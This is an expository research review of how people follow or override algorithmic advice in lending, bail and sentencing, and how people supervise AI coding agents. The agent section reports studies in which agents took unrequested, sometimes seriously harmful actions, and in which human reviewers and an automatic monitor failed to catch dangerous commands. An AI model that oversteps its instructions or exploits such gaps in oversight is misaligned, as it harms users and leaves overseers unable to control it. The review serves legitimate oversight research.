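One application for a €4,000 loan on 4 May 2009 shows what could happen. The bank required a rating of 11 or better.

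| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03 pm | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:14 pm | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:15:00 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but officer rejects it |
| 4:15:31 pm | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | Automatic rejection |
| 4:16 pm | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer makes the loan |

The officer's last change is hard to explain as a correction. After entering debts of €19,000 and failing, the officer went back to €10,000 within a minute.

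Changing the debt figure was effective because debts were the denominator in both of the main ratios behind the financial score. The customer had €1,800 in assets and monthly costs of €1,080. Between the first and last attempts, assets divided by debts rose from 0.08 to 0.18, and income minus costs, divided by debts, rose from 0.036 to 0.087, almost entirely because a debt was left out. Leaving out a debt was also safer than inventing income, which had to be supported by a salary certificate in the bank's files.

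### Evidence that these were not corrections

A second attempt can be honest, because an officer may mistype a salary or learn about an asset during the conversation. So Berg and colleagues looked for patterns that honest corrections would not produce.

On 1 January 2009, the bank raised its standards by moving the cut-off from 14 to 11, but left officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications that first received a 12 had previously passed, and officers had made an average of 1.93 attempts at each. After the change, these applications failed, and the average rose to 2.76. The average hardly changed for applications first rated between 1 and 10, which passed under both rules. Typing mistakes do not readily explain the extra attempts, because there is no reason for such mistakes to become more common only at the ratings that had just become unacceptable.

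The researchers also ran a regression discontinuity analysis and found that attempts jumped at the cut-off in both periods. Officers made more attempts when the loan was larger and when they had completed a smaller share of their applications in the previous three months.

Default rates are the more direct test. If an officer corrects a mistake, the final rating is right, and the number of attempts should not help predict default. If the officer removes real debts, the borrower is riskier than the final rating implies. Suppose borrowers who deserve an 11 default 8% of the time and those who deserve a 12 default 12% of the time. If officers get some of the 12s rated as 11s, borrowers rated 11 after several attempts will include more of these riskier borrowers, and so will default more often than those rated 11 on the first attempt.

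The bank's loans followed this pattern. Among loans with a final rating of 11 after the change, 7.8% defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, and 10.1% if the officer had made more. Before the change, the gap appeared at a rating of 14, with default rates of 7.1% and 12.2%. At other ratings, default rates did not differ significantly with the number of attempts.

Defaults were more common after quick attempts than after slow ones, and also more common after reductions in debts and costs. The first rating predicted default, but the improvement from the first rating to the last did not. If officers had mostly been adding accurate information, the improvement should have helped to predict who would repay.

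Most of the roughly 35,000 applications that were below the cut-off on the first attempt were still below it on the last, but 16% had moved above it. Some of these changes were probably legitimate, so the 16% is not a rate of manipulation. All the officers were paid for volume, so the study cannot show how much less they would have manipulated applications under another bonus scheme.

### Why an audit finds no override

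The bank's main systems kept only the last attempt. They list the €4,000 loan with debts of €10,000, a rating of 11 and an approval, as the rules require. An auditor who compared ratings with decisions would find that every loan had met the cut-off, and would not see that this decision matched the recommendation because the officer had changed the recommendation first.

Even at a bank with no overrides, a loan officer could decide the outcome for applicants near the cut-off by choosing what information to enter. The pretrial officers in Virginia who interpreted the employment question differently had the same kind of influence. The absence of overrides therefore does not by itself show that a bank has handed the decision to its score, which is the question courts must settle under the SCHUFA ruling.

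Berg and colleagues could study the manipulation because a little-used risk management system stored every attempt, and officers generally did not know about it. Other lenders could keep a similar log and check whether repeated attempts cluster around the cut-off and predict default there. They could also check the debts that officers enter against the customer's credit file. This bank already checked documents at random, but such checks are less useful for debts because an omitted debt leaves no document to inspect.

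A log becomes less informative once officers know about it, because they can work out the figures before entering any. Officers' experience with the system may also make the log less informative. Loans from officers who had used the system more defaulted at higher rates, even after the researchers accounted for the number of attempts on each loan, possibly because these officers had learned which figures to change and needed fewer tries.

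## Experiments with hypothetical cases, surveys and interviews

The European bank's log records that a loan officer cut a customer's debts from €23,000 to €10,000, but not why. To find out why people depart from advice, researchers give participants invented cases that differ in one detail, or ask officials to explain their decisions. The researchers know everything a participant knows about an invented case, so private information cannot explain the result. But these experiments leave out the real consequences of a bad decision, such as someone going to jail or a newspaper reporting it.

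### One risk assessment, two defendants

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned versions of the case. Two versions described the man as a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and two as a computer technician with a degree. One version in each pair included a risk assessment, which was the same for both backgrounds.

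*The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a research summary from Palo Alto University, gives the probability that judges chose jail or prison. This report adds the averages.

| | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% | 52.7% |
| With risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% | 52.8% |

The gap between the two men moved by about 30 percentage points, from 14 in the poorer man's favour to 17 against him, but a court that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would have seen no change. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that shift is roughly 21 points either way, so the shift is probably real but could be much smaller than 30 points.

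Skeem and her co-authors suggest that poverty can make a defendant seem to judges less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Seeing a risk assessment may have turned the judges' attention from blame to risk. The researchers chose a borderline case, where either probation or incarceration was possible. They expect weaker effects in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

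Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, asked judges about a hypothetical adolescent who had pleaded guilty to theft. Some descriptions gave him few risk factors and others gave him several, and only some included a rating from a risk tool. The rating had no significant effect on where the judges wanted to place him, or on how blameworthy or treatable they thought he was. But when he had several risk factors, the rating led judges to recommend more intensive programmes and to agree with each other more.

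This result doesn't contradict the sentencing experiment. Only 139 judges remained in the analysis, and one comparison was between groups of 28 and 45 judges. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a difference of more than 20 points in a yes-or-no decision. The changes for each defendant in the sentencing experiment were smaller, at about 15 points.

### A new estimate or a new threshold

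In the release-threshold model, a score can change a decision by changing the judge's estimate of the risk or how much risk the judge will accept. The sentencing experiment could not separate these two effects. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate them.

Green and Chen recruited 2,140 members of the public online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw an algorithm's risk estimate and others did not. About a quarter of the participants estimated each person's risk, while the others decided whether to detain the defendant or reject the loan. Nobody did both, because asking for an estimate would have drawn attention to risk. The researchers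 used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to represent what those making decisions believed.

They then modelled how decisions depended on this perceived risk. For defendants, the logarithm of the odds of detention was

−2.74 + 0.60*r* without the score, and

−3.88 + 0.87*r* with it,

where *r* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, so that a 30% risk is 3. The table converts these equations, and the equivalent ones for loans, into percentages.

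| | Detention, no score | Detention, score shown | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at a perceived risk of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Rate at a perceived risk of 60% | 70% | 79% | 37% | 62% |
| Perceived risk at which the rate reaches 50% | 46% | 45% | 69% | 52% |

The threshold for detention hardly moved, but decisions followed it more closely. The threshold for rejecting a loan fell by 17 points. The algorithm had reduced the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to more loans. Green and Chen estimate that rejections would have fallen from about 22% to 15% if perceived risk alone had changed. With the lower threshold, they came to about 23%.

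In the bail simulations, the change in how participants weighed risk reduced detention for both Black and white defendants, but more for white defendants, so the racial gap in detention grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Participants did not seem to notice that the score had changed how they weighed risk. Those who had seen it expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

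The loan result depends on the assumption that deciders and estimators held the same beliefs. Estimators could earn up to an extra dollar for accuracy, while deciders received a flat fee, so estimators had more reason to adopt the algorithm's figure. If deciders had mostly ignored the score, rejections would have stayed near 22%, and the method would have counted this as increased caution. Their decisions about individual applicants moved partly in line with the new estimates, so they did not ignore the score completely.

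The bail result may also have a simpler explanation. People who have all seen the same score probably disagree less about a defendant's risk, so the average estimate is closer to each person's own. Their decisions will then seem to follow risk more closely, even if they give it the same weight as before.

### Overseeing a system that discriminates

European law relies on people to catch discrimination by algorithms. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

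Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Hiring professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums correctly, and banking professionals earned more if the person they chose had repaid more.

A third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third had a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

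Participants followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, but followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

Although the advice had only a weak influence, it changed who got chosen. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system the gender difference disappeared, and with the generic system women were at a disadvantage. The fair system did not remove the preference for Germans. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy group, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. That conclusion is reasonable, but the professionals also had a financial reason to accept discriminatory advice. They earned money by picking people who performed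 well, and in the researchers' tests the generic models were right about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair ones.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when it shared their preferences. They cite earlier research on selective reliance, including a 2023 paper by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on public-sector decisions, which suggests that people use advice more when it supports what they already believe. But agreement is weak evidence of selective reliance, because a manager who prefers German applicants will often agree with a system that also prefers them, even without reading its advice.

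A better test is whether the advice changes people's choices more when it confirms their preferences. It did not in this experiment, where participants' own preferences had about the same influence on their choices with the fair system, the generic system and no system at all.

The experiment also left out the participants' employers. The 13 professionals who took part in follow-up interviews described their role as representing their company and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the system. A bank's policy might therefore affect how its staff oversee an algorithm more than their own views on fairness do.

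### Advice that judges did not need

Officials often ignore a tool simply because it doesn't help them. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. The tool adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and other factors, but judges never see the total. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the total is low or high and "NA" if it is in the middle.

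"Additional Information" is a recommendation to seek more facts before sentencing, usually by ordering a background report. The wording is the same whether the tool rates someone as especially safe or especially dangerous. An earlier version showed judges the score, but the state's sentencing commission removed the score after critics argued that the tool would worsen racial bias.

Only two of the judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Most already had fixed habits, ordering reports in every trial case, only in serious cases or almost never. Nearly half the judges found the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties they contained facts a judge could learn by talking to the defendant.

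Other judges did not know what the tool was. Several asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed the information campaign.

Some judges thought following the advice could do harm. A background report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence might have to wait for it in jail. One judge refused to treat a computer program as a reason to hold someone for "8 more weeks." A judge could therefore accept the tool's prediction and still override its recommendation.

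Judges also worried about racial bias and about reducing a person to a number. But distrust usually came up later in the interviews, after Pruss had asked about concerns. A small majority of the judges also supported using risk tools at some stage of the criminal process. Pruss therefore argues that a general distrust of algorithms does not explain why the judges ignored this one.

Pruss tried to recruit 86 judges and got 15. This is a small sample, and these judges were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues. However, their claim that they ignored the tool is unusually credible because the commission's own data also showed no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

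Poor understanding extends beyond Pennsylvania. Pruss cites *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, as finding that Virginia's judges differed greatly in their attitudes to and knowledge of risk assessment. According to Jonnson and Viljoen, judges in earlier surveys, including two about Virginia's tool, said that such tools made sentencing more objective and provided information they would otherwise lack. Some also worried that the tools ignored individual circumstances or lacked supporting evidence. Different views of the same tool could help explain why some Virginia judges responded to it much more than others.

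### Protecting professional judgement

Nine of the Pennsylvania judges told Pruss, without prompting, that judges don't like being told what to do, though none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven judges considered their own sentencing better than their colleagues', and one said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot".

Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin reported similar resistance in a 2021 paper based on fieldwork with police officers and court staff. Both groups feared that managers would use algorithms to monitor them and reduce their discretion. According to Pruss, they responded by dragging their feet and making the data less useful. Riley cites research in which police officers ignored recommended patrol areas and interfered with the antennae on their cars to stop managers listening to them. In a 2017 paper, Christin had already described judges and prosecutors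 who resisted a pretrial tool.

Judges in Pennsylvania ignored the sentencing tool even though nobody was using it to monitor them. Fear of surveillance can lead people to resist a tool, but it isn't the only reason tools go unused.

Some judges defend their discretion by pointing to the facts of particular cases. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, described dismissing a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score came from a long criminal history. Garcia also objected to low scores for people carrying guns with high-capacity magazines, because the tool did not account for weapons. Months later, Esthappan watched Garcia order detention in such a case despite the defendant's low score.

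Overrides like these, in both directions, fit the explanation that people use information the algorithm lacks. But a judge can sincerely believe a fact matters and still misjudge its importance, as the less skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did with out-of-state addresses.

Judges may also rely on a score because they have no time to check it. One judge told Esthappan that when rushing into court unprepared, they would turn straight to the number in the file. Another found very high and very low scores useful but middling ones unhelpful, much like the child-welfare workers whose discussions Wildeman analysed. Judges this rushed may follow a score they would question if they had more time, as the model of the effort of checking predicts.

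### Fear of blame

Several judges in Esthappan's study feared seeing their decisions in the news. Judges in one county spoke of the "local newspaper rule," which meant avoiding any decision that could put them in the next day's paper. The judges described no similar public reaction to detaining someone who would have caused no trouble if released.

A risk score can give judges some protection for both lenient and harsh decisions. One judge admitted to sometimes citing the score to justify a bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. This is close to the mechanism Albright proposed to explain why lenient recommendations made Kentucky's judges more lenient. Esthappan puts more emphasis on judges using scores to justify harsh decisions, and also observed them setting aside inconvenient scores with the words "despite the" score.

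The pretrial officers who prepare recommendations for judges also worry about blame. In Riley's interviews, one said that he would recommend against bond in a rape case even if the tool recommended release. If the defendant was released, he wanted the judge to be responsible, or in his words, "let the judge override me". Another agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the software's recommendations did not represent the opinion of anyone on its staff.

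One officer's harsh overrides came from concern for defendants' safety rather than fear of blame. She recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin daily because she thought they might die if released. She was trying to prevent deaths, while the tool predicts missed court dates and arrests.

Virginia's guidelines tell pretrial officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that officers could get around this limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in their report without recording an override. One officer told her that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, he would change the answers about employment or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes kept the new answers if he thought they were legitimate. This is similar to how loan officers at the European bank re-entered customers' debts.

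These practices complicate studies of judges. If an officer recommends detention partly to avoid blame and the judge agrees, the court's records show a judge following advice, but the judge may not know the officer's motive.

### What people say and what they do

Surveys suggest that judges follow advice more often than court records show. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey in which 79% of judges said they always or often made decisions in line with a pretrial tool's recommendations. In Kentucky, however, the median judge overrode the release default about two-thirds of the time, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. These courts may be unusual, and "often" can mean different things to different judges. Judges who like risk tools may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

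Only 63% of the judges in the same survey said they always or often agreed with the scores. Some judges therefore seem to follow advice more often than they agree with it. Fear of blame or lack of time could explain this.

Interviews are useful for finding practices that records don't show, such as changing an answer to see how the score changes. They are less reliable as evidence about why people made their decisions. Green and Chen's participants did not recognise how the score had affected them, and judges may be no better at observing themselves. The mid-Atlantic judges who became harsher after an alarming but unrelated case might not have noticed its effect, and even if they had, they would have been unlikely to give it as a reason.

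### Group differences in experiments and in the field

The 30-point reversal between poor and affluent defendants is far larger than the group differences in most of the field studies. In American mortgage lending, for instance, the unexplained racial gap in denials was 1 to 2 points. An experiment can exaggerate a difference by using a borderline case and a short file in which the defendant's background stands out.

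But studies of real courts could also miss an effect like this one, because they usually compare defendants by race, age or sex and not by wealth. Virginia's tool added points for unemployment, so poorer defendants there probably had higher scores, which would make it harder to separate the judges' reactions from the effect of the scores themselves. In the experiment, both men had the same risk assessment, so only the judges' reactions could produce the reversal.

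Green and Chen's result on race is closer to the field evidence. In their simulations, the racial gap in detention widened by 1.9 points. In Virginia, the racial gap in incarceration may have widened by about 4 points among the judges who responded most to their tool, but there was no detectable widening across the state.

The evidence on age is less consistent. Seeing the algorithm's estimate prompted Green and Chen's participants to consider a defendant's age when estimating risk. But Virginia's judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency, even though their tool counted it as a risk factor. The online participants had no sentencing tradition to uphold, so their responses may be a poor guide to how experienced judges react when a tool conflicts with such a tradition.

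In child welfare, the workers' explanation is harder to test. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, whom Pruss quotes, wrote that the racial gap in Allegheny County's decisions was smaller because call screeners were "making holistic risk assessments and adjusting for the algorithm's limitations". The county's records fit that explanation, but the gap would also have narrowed if screeners had simply followed the score loosely. Screeners may well have corrected the tool's mistakes about particular families, but those corrections may not be the main reason the gap was smaller.

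## People supervising AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, some of which a person may have to approve. A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a broken web page. The agent reads the files, rewrites some of them and runs commands to test the result. Before some steps, it stops and shows a prompt, such as a request to delete a folder, which the programmer approves or rejects. A rejection is equivalent to an override, and the share of prompts that people approve is an adherence rate.

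### What differs from a risk score

A bail judge makes one decision per defendant, but a single instruction to an AI agent can lead to many actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, found that each user instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users don't have to approve all of these, but they may still face dozens of approval requests in a day.

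A risk score has no effect until an official acts on it, but an AI agent's command can delete a database as soon as it runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that if an agent asks about an irreversible step only after taking it, the person supervising it has been notified but has no control over that step.

Supervisors may also understand too little of an agent's work to check it. A judge who ranks defendants less accurately than a risk score still knows what jail is, but an accountant may approve a typed command with no idea what it does. In Anthropic's data, 29% of code-producing sessions run by people outside software jobs verifiably succeeded, close to the 34% for people in software jobs. Many of those outside software jobs probably could not have checked the individual steps of the work they were directing.

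Mistakes can also be hard to see. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that get the state of a task wrong and carry the error into later steps before anyone notices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing the finished output does not reliably catch such errors.

Supervision of AI agents is easier to study than judges' use of algorithmic advice in one respect, though. Researchers can insert an action they know to be wrong and count how many supervisors stop it, whereas nobody knows in advance which recommendations about real defendants are wrong.

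### Commands approved, plans rejected

Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for single actions at 93%.

A 3% rejection rate is as ambiguous here as in a public agency, because most commands are harmless. The figure for plans at least shows that users do not approve everything an agent proposes.

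Part of the gap may arise because a plan combines many choices. If a plan contained 16 independent choices and a user would accept each one 97% of the time, the user would accept the whole plan only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶) and reject it 39% of the time. Real plans are not built like that, but the example shows that users could reject plans far more often than single choices without paying more attention to plans.

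Users also seem to care more about the content of plans than of commands. In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Reviewing a plan lets users correct misunderstandings, while commands usually concern details they have already left to the agent.

The 97% also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves certain commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

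### One dangerous command

To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped it.

Anthropic ran the same commands past its own automatic check, a language model that blocks risky actions. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

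| | Automatic check blocks | Automatic check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The automatic check missed 116 commands. If a tester had also reviewed each of them, 110 would still have gone through, so human review at this level of attention would have added very little to the automatic check.

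Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. The decline may reflect habituation, but testers who click faster also reach 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

The 13.6% detection rate is poor, but it could be a good deal higher among people with real projects, who might read more carefully than testers with nothing of their own at risk in a test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used these data to justify making the automatic check the default for many customers from 14 August 2026.

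Anthropic's evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The type of check may explain little of this gap if the system flags the two kinds of session for different reasons, or if people choose manual approval for riskier work.

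The comparison also depends on the kind of human review that the machine replaces. In its earlier article, Anthropic reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. It conceded that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the August figures, noted the 11% of commands that the check let through but agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real".

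### More freedom, more interruptions

Anthropic had published figures on experience with Claude Code in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%. (A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

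Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but a turn may also contain more actions when the agent doesn't stop for approval. If it contains twice as many, an interruption rate of 9% per turn means slightly fewer interruptions per action than before.

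The figures also do not follow one group of people as they gain experience. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have wanted more automation from the beginning. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026, reposting Anthropic's text) notes that the default settings required manual approval, so part of the shift may reflect users adjusting the product to preferences they already had.

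The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. These users had private information, like the trade-credit suppliers who knew why a customer paid late. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### What programmers say they check

Independent surveys agree with the company's data, though they rely on people's descriptions of their own habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

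Respondents complied selectively, since 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Almost all were more willing to grant read-only access, and 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little sign, among 203 developers, that those who carefully review the code an agent writes are also more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewing code does not cover the same risks as reviewing actions, because an agent that reads a file of passwords may leave no trace of it in the code.

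Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more.

The developers also differed in how much independence they gave agents. Wu and colleagues asked them about 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. Judges also differ from one another. In Kentucky, a defendant's chance of release without money bail depended heavily on which judge made the decision.

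*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and counted user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files, which gave even a careful reader little information for judging it. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval works.

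### When people do say no

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 113 people with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and blocked 60% of the unnecessary ones.

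One of the seven unrequested actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of this group approved. Some of them may simply have thought the call was a good idea. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

Anthropic's professional testers stopped 14%. The difference may be partly because Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. It may also be because participants saw only 18 prompts, and seven of those were out of bounds, so they soon had reason to check. Participants rejected about 27% of all prompts, counting both necessary and unnecessary actions, which is nine times the rate among Claude Code's users. A low rejection rate may therefore partly reflect how seldom an agent asks for something bad, though people supervising it still need to catch those requests.

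Yan also had another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed each action individually. They saw fewer prompts but blocked only 40% of unrequested actions overall.

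The comparison is not perfectly random, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone. Choosing "ask" may itself have felt like protection. Participants felt equally in control in every version of the experiment, so surveying their confidence would not have shown which version protected them best.

### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied mistakes in an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed a check, and in two it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

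The participants supervising AI agents found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Skill in Python helped, but experience with agents did not. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The gap is concerning if agents mostly attract supervisors who can't do the work themselves.

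Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The bail judges who became harsher after an alarming case also returned to normal, though it took them several shifts.

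### Why judges override and programmers approve

Judges in Kentucky mostly overrode the release default, while Claude Code users rarely reject individual actions. Any explanation of both must also account for the rejected plans.

Fear of blame can explain why judges override advice to release people, but it does not explain programmers' behavior as well. It should make them more cautious where failures are dangerous. Yet Wu and colleagues found that developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These developers may have other safeguards or differ in some other way, but the finding does not suggest that higher stakes alone make people read prompts.

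Differences in goals explain more about when people overrule a system. Kentucky's legislature set a default far more lenient than judges' own standards, so the two were bound to conflict. An agent works from the user's own instructions, so conflict arises mainly when it misunderstands them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, but it cannot explain why 910 testers approved a command that nobody would want.

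The time needed for checking better explains why a programmer might read an agent's plans but approve its commands unread. Suppose one command in 1,000 would cause damage that takes 200 minutes to repair. Reading every command then saves an average of 12 seconds per command. If careful reading takes 30 seconds, a programmer who wants to save time will skip it. If one plan in four is wrong and a wrong plan wastes 40 minutes, reading saves an average of ten minutes per plan, so the same programmer will read the plans. The calculation fails when a rare command can do damage that takes far longer than 200 minutes to repair, and approval prompts are supposed to stop those commands.

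A judge saves much less work by following advice than a programmer does, because the hearing takes place either way and overriding the advice took Kentucky's judges little extra effort. The easiest thing for a busy judge is often to decide as before, while for a busy programmer it is to click "approve". Habit could therefore lead judges to disregard advice and programmers to accept it without checking. Judges in Texas went back to their old bail decisions within two months, while programmers say they read fewer prompts.

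Effort and goals together therefore account for most of the pattern, though it is easy to fit an explanation to known results. Two of the earlier studies offer some independent support. In one, trade-credit suppliers departed further from the recommended amount when a slider made doing so easier. In the other, immigration officers released fewer people once every release required an override. A direct test would reverse the two situations by letting judges accept a recommendation with one click and making programmers retype a command before it runs.

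These studies of agents can't test whether supervisors depart from advice more often for some people than for others with the same score, because the agents' actions concern files, purchases and messages. Their evidence also comes mostly from programming, which made up nearly half of agent activity on Anthropic's public interface in the February study, while finance made up no more than a few percent. A caseworker supervising an agent that handles benefit claims would have less technical knowledge than a programmer but perhaps more reason to think about the person affected.

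### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan simulations with Chen, made the best-known argument against using human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also relies on human oversight.

Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. They miss the algorithm's errors, and when they override it, as judges often do, the result may be no more accurate or fair. Second, because the policies are based on the assumption that oversight works, they make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. The agency can point to the human in charge, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the company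 that sold the tool.

The evidence on agents supports the first point more strongly than the court studies do, and it also illustrates the second. If an agent deletes a customer's records after a programmer approves a prompt, the log will show that the programmer authorised the deletion, even if the prompt was the eightieth that day and did not make the effect clear. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item, Hindi (2025) quotes Green's later remark that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

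Some overseers do well. Allegheny County's call screeners investigated fewer families when the score on their screen was wrongly high, and Colorado's teams seem to have had sound reasons for leaving some top-scoring children alone. Both groups could look at evidence beyond the score and had done the job without the score. The first flaw Green describes therefore does not apply to all oversight, but these cases do not justify requiring a human signature regardless of what that person can see or how much time they have.

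Another reply is that agencies should improve oversight rather than abandon it. Green doubts that better design would be enough, and proposes shifting the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. This addresses the second flaw better than training would, because the agency has to defend the system before any individual overseer can take the blame. But the process would be slow, and public review can't anticipate every action of an agent that chooses its own steps.

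### Fewer prompts, test cases, reasons and trials

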